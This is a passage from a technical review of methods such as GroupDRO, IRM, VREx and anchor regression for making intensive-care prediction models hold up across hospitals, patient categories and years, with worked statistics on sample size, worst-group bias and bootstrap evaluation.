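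| AUROC in the South, by $\lambda$ in the three training regions | Pooled training | GroupDRO | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 | 0.388 | 0.422 | 0.386 | 0.374 |
| 0, 1.0 and 2.0 | 0.556 | 0.614 | 0.557 | 0.571 |
| 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 | 0.209 | 0.214 | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | 0.244 | 0.253 | 0.254 | 0.245 |

The false cue has the same average strength in the first two rows, but its strength varies more between regions in the second. This wider variation raised every method's AUROC by 0.17 to 0.20, and pooled training gained nearly as much as the others. One region in the second row has no false cue, so a model that depends on the cue makes errors there during training. In the last two rows the cue is strong in every region, and wider variation helped much less.

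When choosing groups, it therefore helps to ask whether a misleading relation is absent or reversed in at least one of them. Trauma, surgery and internal disease may well meet that condition for lactate, but they would not for a habit that all three teams in a hospital share.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a shift in the relationship between sex and death. They removed patients from the data so that the death rate in the Midwest group was 80% for men and 5% for women, with similar but weaker patterns in the other training regions. In the South they reversed the pattern, with death rates of 10% for men and 50% for women. When sex was not an input, AUROC in the South was 0.766 for pooled training and between 0.757 and 0.776 for the three methods. When sex was an input, AUROC fell to about 0.65 for all four. No method was both more accurate than pooled training and more equal between men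 and women.

The advice to give a model the reason for admission therefore carries a risk at other hospitals. The differences the model has learned between categories may be wrong there, and it will rely on them more heavily if it is given the category. A complete reversal like the one in this experiment is unlikely for trauma and internal disease, but a milder version could occur at a hospital that sends its surgical patients to intensive care for different reasons.

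### Later years at the same hospital

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) grouped intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV by period (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019), with 9,000 to 10,300 patients in each group. The study trained networks with IRM and GroupDRO, but not VREx, on the first three periods and tested them on the last. Four hours after admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, mechanical ventilation and sepsis.

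Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they first confirmed that an older model could do worse on later patients than a newer one. On patients from 2017–2019, a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower than a model trained on 2017–2019 data. Suppose 100 patients arrive, 11 of whom will develop sepsis, and the alarm goes off at a predicted risk of 10%. The older model would miss 4 of the 11 and raise 25 false alarms if the patients came from 2008–2010, but would miss 5 and raise 32 if they came from 2017–2019.

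Pooled training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised AUROC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049, and the sepsis model would miss only 3 of the 11 patients, with 29 false alarms. IRM, GroupDRO and several other methods did not consistently improve on pooled training on the same years. Some models were significantly better and some significantly worse. The differences in AUROC ranged from −0.003 to 0.050, including those for methods also given unlabelled patients from 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues call these differences small, although the largest is as large as the best gain from six more years of data.

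Tuning mostly picked penalties too weak to affect training, and stronger ones did not perform better. Group DRO did not collapse here, although it had on later admissions in the study by Cheng and colleagues. Because both studies include patients from the same Boston hospital, the difference strengthens the suspicion that poor settings caused that collapse.

### Four databases from three countries

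Rockenschaub and colleagues ran the largest of the older studies, harmonising 334,812 intensive care stays from Amsterdam, HiRID, eICU and MIMIC-IV. To predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, they first trained models on a single source, then trained models on three sources and tested them on the fourth.

Models trained on a single source often transferred badly. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.21, for a kidney injury model trained in Amsterdam and tested in eICU. In Amsterdam 72% of stays were surgical, while in eICU 79% were medical. This drop is one of the few pieces of evidence on how models transfer between clinical categories, but it is weak because the sources also differ in country, care and the rate of kidney injury (19% against 38%).

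Models trained on pooled data from three sources did roughly as well on the fourth as the best model trained on just one of the three, with some exceptions for kidney injury. This helps because a developer can't know in advance which single source will transfer best. But the pooled models often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still have to recalibrate them.

The study tested VREx and GroupDRO on the same three-source data, but not IRM.

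| AUROC on the source left out of training | Amsterdam | HiRID | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death: pooled training | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.827 | 0.833 |
| Death: VREx | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Death: GroupDRO | 0.823 | 0.801 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| Kidney injury: pooled training | 0.856 | 0.683 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Kidney injury: VREx | 0.802 | 0.754 | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Kidney injury: GroupDRO | 0.856 | 0.686 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
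| Sepsis: pooled training | 0.742 | 0.746 | 0.711 | 0.787 |
| Sepsis: VREx | 0.674 | 0.688 | 0.672 | 0.728 |
| Sepsis: GroupDRO | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.714 | 0.785 |

On average over the twelve tests, GroupDRO scored 0.001 higher than pooled training and VREx scored 0.038 lower. The study's finding that GroupDRO never did worse than pooled training depends on a significance test. GroupDRO scored more than 0.01 lower for sepsis in two sources, but each comparison used only five pairs of models. With so few pairs, a result can meet the study's threshold of p < 0.1 only if all five differences are in the same direction.

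VREx produced both the largest gain, 0.071 for kidney injury in HiRID, and the largest loss, 0.148 for kidney injury in eICU. Unequal base rates do not explain this pattern well, even though VREx penalises a model for them. VREx worsened sepsis predictions in every source, although sepsis rates varied only from 4.2% to 6.6% between sources, and did little damage to predictions of death, where rates varied from 5.5% to 15.8%. The models predicted death once per stay but the other two outcomes every hour, which may have called for different penalty weights.

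### An accuracy equal to the share of survivors

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduces a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks on tabular data. Its intensive care tasks group MIMIC-III patients by type of health insurance. The mortality task tests models on patients with Medicare or Medicaid, the American public programmes mainly for older people and people on low incomes, after training them on patients with other kinds of insurance. A related task predicts stays of more than three days, with Medicare patients as the test group.

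A third task, with groups closer to clinical categories, is to predict whether diabetic patients return to hospital within 30 days. Patients are grouped by how they were admitted, for example through a doctor's referral or a transfer. Models are trained on 20 groups and tested on patients admitted through the emergency room.

The first row of the table shows the score a model would get by predicting that every patient survives, leaves within three days or stays out of hospital.

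| Accuracy on the test group | Death in hospital | Stay over three days | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" for every patient | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.506 |
| GroupDRO | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.600 |
| IRM | 0.876 | 0.544 | 0.550 |
| VREx | 0.876 | 0.545 | 0.506 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.877 | 0.544 | 0.612 |
| CatBoost | 0.892 | 0.674 | 0.618 |

In the mortality task, 12.4% of the test patients died, so the three methods' accuracy of 0.876 is exactly the share who survived. They almost certainly predicted survival for everyone. A model can do this and still rank patients well by risk, because when deaths are uncommon it may give no one a risk above 50%. The second task makes this explanation less plausible, because the three methods again scored the same as a constant answer even though nearly half of the patients had a long stay. A model with useful predictions should have given some of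 those patients a probability above 50%.

The ordinary network failed in the same way, so the special objectives did not cause the failure. CatBoost, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, learned something from the same records, possibly because the inputs had very different scales, which can disrupt a network but hardly affects trees. In the mortality task, CatBoost's extra 1.6 percentage points of accuracy mean about 220 more correct predictions among 13,544 patients.

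Even CatBoost's drop in accuracy, from 0.934 on familiar patients to 0.892 on new ones, is mostly due to a fall in the share of patients who survived, from 0.915 to 0.876. For mortality, the benchmark therefore mainly measures how many of the test patients died.

The readmission results are more informative because the ordinary network did learn to predict readmission. It outscored all three methods, and VREx again scored the same as giving every patient the same prediction. Across the benchmark, Gardner and colleagues found that robust methods narrowed the accuracy gap between familiar and new groups by lowering accuracy on the familiar groups, without raising it on the new ones.

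### Anchor regression across nine databases

More recent work has changed what the penalty measures. *Anchor regression* penalises a model if its errors in a group do not average out to zero. The groups come from a variable called the anchor, such as the database a patient belongs to. For a numerical outcome the objective is

$$\min_f \sum_g \left[ \sum_{i \in g} \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + (\gamma - 1)\, n_g\, \bar r_g^{\,2} \right],$$

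where $\bar r_g$ is the average error in group $g$ and $n_g$ its number of observations. At $\gamma = 1$ this is pooled training. If the predictions for 1,000 patients are too low by 0.1 on average, a $\gamma$ of 5 adds $4 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 40$ to the objective.

Large errors add almost nothing to the invariant risk minimisation penalty if predictions are too high as often as they are too low. The penalty therefore does not increase just because a group's cases are harder to predict, which avoids the main weakness of VREx. However, if patients in one hospital have worse outcomes for a reason missing from the records, the penalty pushes the model to explain the difference with whatever inputs happen to vary between hospitals.

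Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied a linear version of the method and a new version based on boosted trees to 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents. They used six databases for training, leaving out each in turn to test on. They used the other three only for testing because they are so different: a group of hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a Chinese children's hospital, and patients with suspected infection at another Chinese hospital.

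For predicting creatinine 24 hours ahead, the penalty reduced the boosted trees' mean squared error by about 1% in four databases and about 3% in the children's hospital. The linear version improved by 1% to 3% in the children's hospital, the infection database and a database from Salzburg. For predicting severe kidney injury, AUPRC improved by about 1% in some databases and 4% in the children's hospital.

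To judge whether 1% matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients from the new hospital a purely local model would need to perform as well. In several databases, the best penalty roughly doubled that number. Error falls slowly as a local dataset grows, so a 1% reduction can equal the gain from many extra patients.

These figures compare the same learner on the same data at every $\gamma$, so the gain comes from the penalty. But each figure is for the $\gamma$ that worked best on that test database, which a developer would not know. Choosing $\gamma$ by leaving out one training database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the three most different databases. A developer would probably get only part of the gain.

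Two further findings make it less certain that the penalty works by finding causal relations. In the linear version, making an ordinary penalty on the size of the coefficients ten times stronger made the best anchor penalty about ten times weaker, so the two penalties may partly have the same effect. The choice of groups also mattered little. For predicting lactate, the linear version could improve on pooled training in Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital with every anchor the researchers tried: the database alone, the database combined with type of admission, insurance, ward and year, diagnosis codes, and even individual patient identifiers.

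Of the training groups used in this line of work, those based on diagnosis codes and admission types (surgical, medical or other) are the closest to clinical categories. The results suggest that such groups can help a model transfer to a new hospital, but do not show whether the model performs better for the worst-off category.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, had already extended anchor regression to use differences in the spread of the data as well as in its averages. Their objective starts from the lowest group risk and adds the average amount by which the groups exceed it:

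$$\min_f \left[ R_{\min}(f) + \gamma \sum_g \omega_g \big( R_g(f) - R_{\min}(f) \big) \right].$$

The $\omega_g$ are fixed weights that add up to one. When $\gamma = 1$, the objective is a weighted average of the group risks, as in pooled training. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the easiest group can get a negative weight, as in VREx. With equal $\omega_g$ and $\gamma = 2$, surgery in the invented hospital would have a weight of −0.33 and the other two groups would each have 0.67.

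Shen and colleagues prove that the method protects a linear model against shifts in the directions in which the training groups already differ. The basic version of the theorem requires a baseline group that, in every direction, varies no more than any other group. Surgery has a low loss in the invented hospital because its death rate is low, which doesn't show that surgical patients are such a baseline.

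### A combined penalty at four hospital systems

*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a larger gain from a method with two penalties. The first is adversarial: a separate network predicts the hospital from the model's learned features, and the model is trained to make those predictions less accurate. The second resembles IRM. It finds the best linear classifier for each hospital and sums the squared distances between these classifiers.

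The researchers trained on three unnamed hospital systems and tested on a fourth, with death, readmission and sudden deterioration as the outcomes.

| Results at the hospital system left out of training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 0.819 |
| IRM-like penalty only | 0.831 |
| Adversarial penalty only | 0.834 |
| Both penalties | 0.842 |

Calibration error also fell, from 0.055 to 0.039, and performance at the training hospitals did not get worse. If the figures are right, the IRM-like term adds 0.012 by itself, or 0.008 when added to the adversarial term, which is about a third to a half of the total gain of 0.023.

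It is hard to say whether they will hold up. The comparison uses only one held-out hospital system and has no confidence intervals. The difference of 0.008 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs in several of the older studies. The baselines are ordinary training and two forms of pretraining, so the results don't show whether Group DRO, VREx or standard IRM would have done as well.

The IRM-like penalty also has a theoretical weakness. The network can shrink the distances between classifiers by scaling up its features, without changing any prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues closed this loophole in IRMv1. The penalty may still help if another part of the network keeps the scale of the features steady.

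The adversarial penalty is questionable where base rates differ. If the death rate at one hospital is twice that at another, accurate predictions reveal something about which hospital a patient is in. Removing all information about the hospital would therefore remove some information about risk. The conflict would be worse if the groups were trauma, surgery and internal disease, because their death rates differ more than those of most hospitals. Zhang and Li assume that local practice affects only what staff record, not the outcome, which is a strong assumption about a hospital's care.

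### Separating disease from enrolment

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) deals with a different source of false relations, which is how patients are enrolled in a dataset. If a memory clinic enrols older people with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it, every measurement that changes with age will look like a sign of the disease. *DISCERN* tries to remove the part of the evidence that comes from enrolment and keep the rest.

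They explain the aim with a small example. Let $S$ be $+1$ for patients with a disease and $-1$ for the others, let $B$ be $+1$ for old and $-1$ for young, and let a test result be

$$D = S + B + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the training data, age and disease agree for 90% of patients. In a new dataset they agree for 10%. Guessing the disease from age alone is wrong 10% of the time at first and 90% of the time later. Using the sign of $D - B$ is wrong about 2.3% of the time in both. This rule still uses age, but only to interpret the test result.

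The same idea suits clinical categories fairly well. A model could compare a lactate value with what is usual after heart surgery without using the surgery itself to predict the outcome. IRM's constraint does not require the model to do this.

In real data, the inputs that correspond to $B$ are not labelled and the underlying disease state is not observed. The method infers both from how patients' characteristics shift between datasets, then subtracts the enrolment part from the evidence. In a simulation where enrolment reversed, this correction raised the AUROC for recognising the disease state from 0.043 to 0.883, and in a second set-up from 0.265 to 0.825. A correction in a random direction did not help. The correction therefore works when its assumptions hold, although the researchers gave it the true underlying variables in these simulations.

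Zhu and colleagues used real records to predict death, training on either eICU or MIMIC-IV and testing on the other. AUROC was 0.036 higher than with matched pooled training in one direction and 0.035 higher in the other. In tests by Rockenschaub and colleagues, the largest gain for death was 0.015, from GroupDRO on MIMIC-IV, but those models had three training sources rather than one.

Zhu and colleagues call these experiments exploratory, and the correction may not have caused the gain. DISCERN also changes the encoder and adds a model of the disease state, so we cannot tell from the total gain how much the correction contributes. The theory requires at least three source datasets with different enrolment, but each transfer starts from a single database, which would have to be divided to meet that requirement. The theory also assumes that the underlying variables follow bell-shaped distributions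 in coordinates shared by all the datasets, and finding such coordinates in raw hospital records is a separate problem. Better evidence about a disease state also does not necessarily improve the prediction of death, which depends on many other factors.

### When the new hospital has some patients of its own

In all these tests, the developer is assumed to have no outcomes from the new hospital. Hospitals often have some, and training on them can help more than any of the penalties. On the PadChest images, training on local data gained 0.12 for pneumonia, while the three methods gained almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained only on local data beat the special methods in almost all their experiments, though it would also learn any false relations in that hospital's data.

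Comparing an imported model with one trained locally also shows whether the imported model performs as well as it could. A sepsis model that Rockenschaub and colleagues trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 on the same MIMIC-IV patients. The eICU model avoided a drop in score only because sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV.

Londschien and colleagues describe three situations, depending on how many local patients a hospital has data on. With very few, the hospital should use the external model unchanged. With more, it should adjust that model to its own patients, for example by keeping the structure of the decision trees and updating the values they predict. With many, the external data add nothing, and the hospital should train its own model from scratch.

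The boundaries depend on how unusual the hospital is. For creatinine at the Chinese children's hospital, a local model needed fewer than 100 patients to match the best model trained on the six other databases, even though the anchor penalty had reduced the error most there.

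## How should groups, settings and tests be chosen so that a gain can be trusted?

Many of the AUROC gains reported for Group DRO, IRM and VREx are only 0.01 to 0.04. Grouping the patients differently, choosing the penalty weight by a different rule or using a small test set can each produce or hide a difference of that size.

### Groups for training

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) trained 306 models on four datasets, including CheXpert, and defined the groups in 15 ways. Compared with ordinary training, some groupings raised the AUROC by more than 0.10, while others lowered it by up to 0.04. Grouping by a characteristic such as sex gave worse results than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. Worst-group accuracy under GroupDRO and resampling also rose or fell depending on the grouping.

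Reweighting can only change the proportions of the groups it is given. Suppose staff order a certain test for 90% of the patients who die and 10% of those who survive, among men and women alike. Reweighting men and women doesn't change that relation, so a model will rely on the test as much as before. It may also predict worse, because extra weight on the smaller group makes training noisier. Before reweighting two groups because of a gap in performance, the developer therefore also needs some idea of what misleads the model and whether it differs between the groups.

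Few researchers have grouped patients by clinical variables. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in health AI from 2020 to 2024. Demographic groups appeared in 66 (90%) and clinical groups in only 10 (14%). The clinical variables included type of cancer, tumour size and body mass index, but not the reason for admission. The search required the phrase "bias mitigation", so it would have missed studies that used only the term "domain generalisation".

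Mahamadou and colleagues also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three prediction tools at Stanford, and identified 11 groups that the tools might harm. Most of these groups were defined by clinical or socioeconomic circumstances. Before training a model, a hospital could similarly ask its trauma, surgical and medical teams which patients the model is likely to misjudge and why.

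### The injured patient who needs surgery

The three clinical categories overlap. A patient with a ruptured spleen after a car crash belongs to both trauma and surgery, and the rule for grouping such patients can change which group looks worst off.

Suppose the invented hospital has 10,000 patients, and 600 of its 1,500 trauma patients have an operation. The injuries that need surgery are more severe, so 14% of these 600 die, compared with 4% of the other trauma patients.

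| Rule for injured patients who have surgery (invented numbers) | Trauma: patients and death rate | Surgery: patients and death rate | Log loss of the crude rule: trauma, surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as trauma | 1,500, 8% | 3,500, 5% | 0.28, 0.20 |
| Count them as surgery | 900, 4% | 4,100, 6.3% | 0.17, 0.24 |

The crude rule predicts outcomes less well for trauma than for surgery under the first grouping rule, but better under the second. GroupDRO could therefore shift its weight between the two groups even though the patients are the same. A developer with enough patients can make injured surgical patients a fourth group. Otherwise, it seems best to fix one grouping rule before training and check whether the conclusions hold under the other.

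The rule should also use only information the hospital has when the model makes its prediction. If the model predicts four hours after admission, the rule can't group patients by whether they had an operation on the second day.

Diagnosis codes break this condition because coders finalise them after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used only these codes to predict death in hospital for 180,640 MIMIC-IV patients and reached an AUROC of 0.976. The strongest predictors included codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which a clinician could not have had in time to act on. Of 92 published models that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same admission, 37 included diagnosis codes as inputs.

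Codes do less damage if they only define the training groups, because GroupDRO, IRM and VREx do not need a group label for a new patient. But they can still distort those groups. A patient who is admitted after a fall and dies of sepsis may have sepsis recorded as the main diagnosis, which would move the death from the trauma group to the internal disease group. Coding habits also differ by type of admission. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that an emergency patient's codes may cover only the presenting complaint, while an inpatient's may include unrelated chronic diseases.

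A present-on-admission flag does not solve the problem, because coders add it after assigning the code. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each item. For clinical categories, the admitting service or the first ward is probably a better source than the discharge diagnosis, provided the record shows when staff entered it.

### Hidden groups inside "internal disease"

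Internal disease includes pneumonia, heart failure, overdoses and much else. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that such failures often don't match the information developers have for defining groups.

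Hidden groups also weaken GroupDRO's guarantee, which assumes that the mix of patients within each group stays the same. Suppose the internal disease loss of 0.36 is an average of 0.32 for most patients and 0.72 for the 10% with severe pneumonia. If a bad winter raises that share to 30%, the loss rises to 0.44, above the supposed limit of 0.36. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of images within the smallest group. Most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and one that had done very well on CelebA lost about 35%.

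An algorithm can search for hidden groups. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) used 60,998 hospital stays to examine a model that predicts deterioration outside intensive care. Their method estimates each patient's expected loss from 91 characteristics, selects the patients with the highest estimates, and then looks for short descriptions of them.

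The model had an AUROC of 0.986 overall, but between 0.81 and 0.93 in the 13 groups the method found. For the 306 patients with both sepsis and acute respiratory failure, it was 0.83. Nine of the groups combine two or more characteristics, so checking one characteristic at a time would have missed them. Some of the drop is expected because very sick patients are harder to rank against each other than against healthier ones. But the AUROC in the worst group improved when the researchers added more training patients from it, so part of the problem was a lack of data.

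Using every hidden group for training would leave too few deaths in each. A reasonable compromise is to train on a few broad groups and then audit the model on many narrower ones. The audit can use information that arrives later, such as discharge codes, because it is not used to make predictions. Groups based on which tests a patient had need extra care. Konti and colleagues note that the share of patients in each of these groups reflects test-ordering habits, which can change.

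### How the settings decide the result

The same method can produce very different models depending on the penalty weight and when training stops. As the penalty grows, VREx can go from balanced training to predicting the same risk for every patient, and GroupDRO may have little effect if training runs too long. So when a developer tries 20 settings, the rule for choosing among the resulting models matters as much as the training objective.

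Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting a model. They compared pooled training with eight other methods, including IRM and GroupDRO but not VREx, on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings of each method per test group and applied three selection rules to the same models. The table gives the results for Colored MNIST, averaged over three tests that each left out a different colour group.

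| Accuracy on the test group, by how the researchers chose the settings | Pooled training | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the training groups | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Leaving out each training group in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Images from the test group | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

IRM leads by nearly 12 points only in the last row. Tuning on the test group is cheating because the test patients' outcomes then help to choose the model, so the test no longer measures performance on an unknown group. A hospital that has such outcomes could use them for training or recalibration instead. Comparing a method tuned on the test group with a baseline tuned without it is even more misleading.

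Averaged over all seven datasets, IRM was 1.0 point behind pooled training under the first rule and 0.3 points ahead when tuned on the test group. No method beat pooled training by more than one point under any rule.

Without the test group, a developer has three main options.

**The average loss on held-out patients from all the known groups** is easy to compute, and it is stable because it uses every patient. But it favours whatever predicts best in the current mix of patients, even a spurious feature, as Zhang and colleagues found when they planted one in their data.

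**Worst-group loss** on held-out patients matches GroupDRO's objective. It requires group labels for validation patients as well as training patients, a burden that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also describes. It depends on one group, so it is noisier than an average. With plain log loss, that group will nearly always be internal disease, so the developer may need to subtract each group's entropy or best achievable loss here too.

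*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) reports that when there are many groups, the average accuracy of the three worst is usually a steadier guide than the accuracy of the worst one alone. With only trauma, surgery and internal disease, this measure would be the equally weighted average over all three groups.

**Testing on a held-out group** most closely matches the problem of predicting for a new kind of patient. The developer trains on surgery and internal disease, tests on trauma, repeats this with each other group left out, and picks the setting with the best average result. This assumes that the next new group will differ from the known ones about as much as they differ from each other.

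Choosing among 20 settings by leaving out each of three groups in turn takes 60 training runs, plus a final one on all the patients. *OoD-Bench* (2021) avoids this rule partly because it takes so much computation and partly because it leaves so little training data when there are only two or three groups. In the invented hospital, leaving out internal disease removes half of the patients and three quarters of the deaths. The penalties then have only two groups to compare, and the penalty weight that works best for two groups may be wrong for three. In the tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, this rule did worse than choosing settings on held-out images from the training groups, by 3.2 points for pooled training.

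Groups and tests should match how the hospital will use the model. If the patient categories stay the same but their proportions change, the worst-group loss or an equally weighted average across groups is suitable. If the model will be used in a new hospital or on a new category, it is more appropriate to leave a group out of training and test on it, provided there are enough groups. Several hospitals or years may work better for this than three clinical categories.

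### How many deaths a comparison needs

Suppose the test set includes 400 trauma patients, 32 of whom died, and the model has an AUROC of 0.80 among them. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the standard error. With $A$ for the AUROC, $n_1$ for the number of deaths and $n_0$ for the number of survivors, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}, \qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

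Here $Q_1 = 0.667$ and $Q_2 = 0.711$, so the standard error is 0.048 and the 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.89. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of deaths, so ten times as many survivors would hardly narrow the interval.

If GroupDRO scores 0.81 on a different set of 400 patients, the difference of 0.01 has a standard error of 0.068 and means nothing. Testing both models on the same patients helps a lot, because a patient who is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation $r$ and the same standard error, then

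$$SE_{\text{difference}} = SE\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, the standard error of the difference is 0.021, still twice the gain. It must fall to about 0.0036 to give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.01 at the 5% significance level. That takes 36 times as many patients, or about 14,400 trauma patients with 1,150 deaths. Without pairing, each model would need about 144,000 patients. With $r = 0.95$, about 7,200 would be enough. The MIMIC-IV injury cohort used by Xu and colleagues has 7,746 stays, and a developer would need most of those for training.

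Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, also calculated the sample sizes needed to compare two tests on the same patients. Detecting an improvement in AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 required between 909 and 3,709 patients with the condition, and as many without it, depending on the type of data and how strongly the two tests agreed. For an improvement to 0.84, the range was 225 to 919, so halving the gain roughly quadruples the number needed.

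Calibration needs even more data. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite rules of thumb of at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. If 8% of trauma patients die, these rules require 1,250 and 2,500 patients respectively. They regard the rules only as a starting point and prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. In one example from *External validation of clinical prediction models*, the 95% interval for the calibration slope was 0.46 wide with 100 events and still 0.33 wide with 200.

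A small test set can therefore hide a real gain as easily as it can produce a false one. If the interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.05, the result is inconclusive.

### The lowest of several noisy scores

Even if a model performs equally well in every group, one group will have the lowest measured score. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 in all three groups of the invented hospital, and the test set has the usual mix of patients.

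| Group (invented numbers) | Test patients | Deaths | Standard error of the AUROC | Chance of looking worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 400 | 32 | 0.048 | 38% |
| Surgery | 933 | 47 | 0.039 | 35% |
| Internal disease | 1,333 | 240 | 0.018 | 27% |

On average, the lowest of the three scores will be about 0.77 and the highest 0.83. A paper could therefore report a gap of 0.06 and a badly served group when neither exists. This becomes more likely with more groups, since each adds another chance of an unlucky score. A method can also appear to help the worst group only because that group's score was unusually low in the first test and moved back towards normal in the next.

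Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the common summaries of differences between groups all have this upward bias, including the gap between best and worst. For the variance they give the size of the error. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error in group $k$ and there are $K$ groups, then on average

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2.$$

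In the table the true variance is zero, but the expected observed variance is 0.0014, or a standard deviation of 0.037 between groups. Subtracting the last term removes this bias. The same bias affects VREx during training, because its penalty is the variance of group risks estimated from batches. With 50 patients per group in each batch, chance would add roughly 0.005 to the invented hospital's true variance of 0.007.

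An ordinary bootstrap still overstates the variance in accuracy between groups, because resampling adds noise to estimates that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with the same true accuracy. Even after the correction above, none of the 95% bootstrap intervals in 1,000 simulations contained the true variance of zero. After a second correction for the noise from resampling, 99.7% of the intervals contained it.

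With three groups, a developer can avoid most of this by identifying the worst group on the validation patients and measuring its performance on the test patients. Picking the lowest score then does not bias the test result. Reporting results for all three groups is better still, because readers can see whether the supposed worst group performs clearly worse than the others.

### Resample patients, not predictions

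When a model makes repeated predictions for each patient, as in the study by Cheng and colleagues, a bootstrap has to resample whole patients.

A *cluster bootstrap* draws patients at random with replacement, keeps all the predictions for each patient drawn, and computes the AUROC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* describes the procedure step by step. To compare two models, a developer should score both on the same draw in each repetition and record the difference. The *pROC* package includes a paired bootstrap, but its standard version resamples single observations, so a developer with repeated predictions per patient has to implement the resampling by patient separately.

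The effect can be large even with few predictions per patient. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 1,579 laboratory sequences from 390 patients, about four each. Resampling by patient widened the intervals by a median factor of 1.47, and by 1.68 on MIMIC-IV. A factor of 1.47 means the data held less than half the information the narrower intervals implied.

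The same patient should never appear in both the training and the test set, even with different admissions. If hospitals are the groups and the claim is about new hospitals, the test set should include more than one new hospital, because results from a single hospital, even on thousands of patients, show only how the model performs there.

### A procedure for one hospital

The steps below put these precautions in order.

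1. **State the use.** Decide whether the model is for the known categories or for new ones, and at what moment it makes its prediction.
2. **Define the groups.** Write a rule that uses only information available at that moment, including a rule for injured patients who need surgery. Count the patients and deaths in each group. With fewer than about 100 deaths in a group's test set, treat its results as a rough indication.
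3. **Build the baselines.** Start with pooled training that has the category as an input, using boosted trees or logistic regression as well as a network. Add a version that recalibrates the pooled model within each group, then balanced training, then a separate model for each group.
4. **Tune every method equally.** Fix the selection rule in advance and give each method the same number of settings to try. Include regularisation and the stopping point in the search, and keep the test patients out of it.
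5. **Repeat the training.** Change the random starting point and the split between training and validation patients. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, including the search for settings, so that a lucky search would not pass for a better method.
6. **Report each group in full.** Give the log loss next to that of the crude rule, the AUROC, the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, the calibration slope, and the missed cases and false alarms at the threshold that staff will use.
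7. **Report paired differences.** Compare each method with the best baseline in every group, with intervals that come from resampling patients.
8. **Test again elsewhere.** Use a later year or another hospital before relying on the gain.

For the threshold in step 6, *net benefit* combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. If staff act on any risk above $t$, it is

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{n} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

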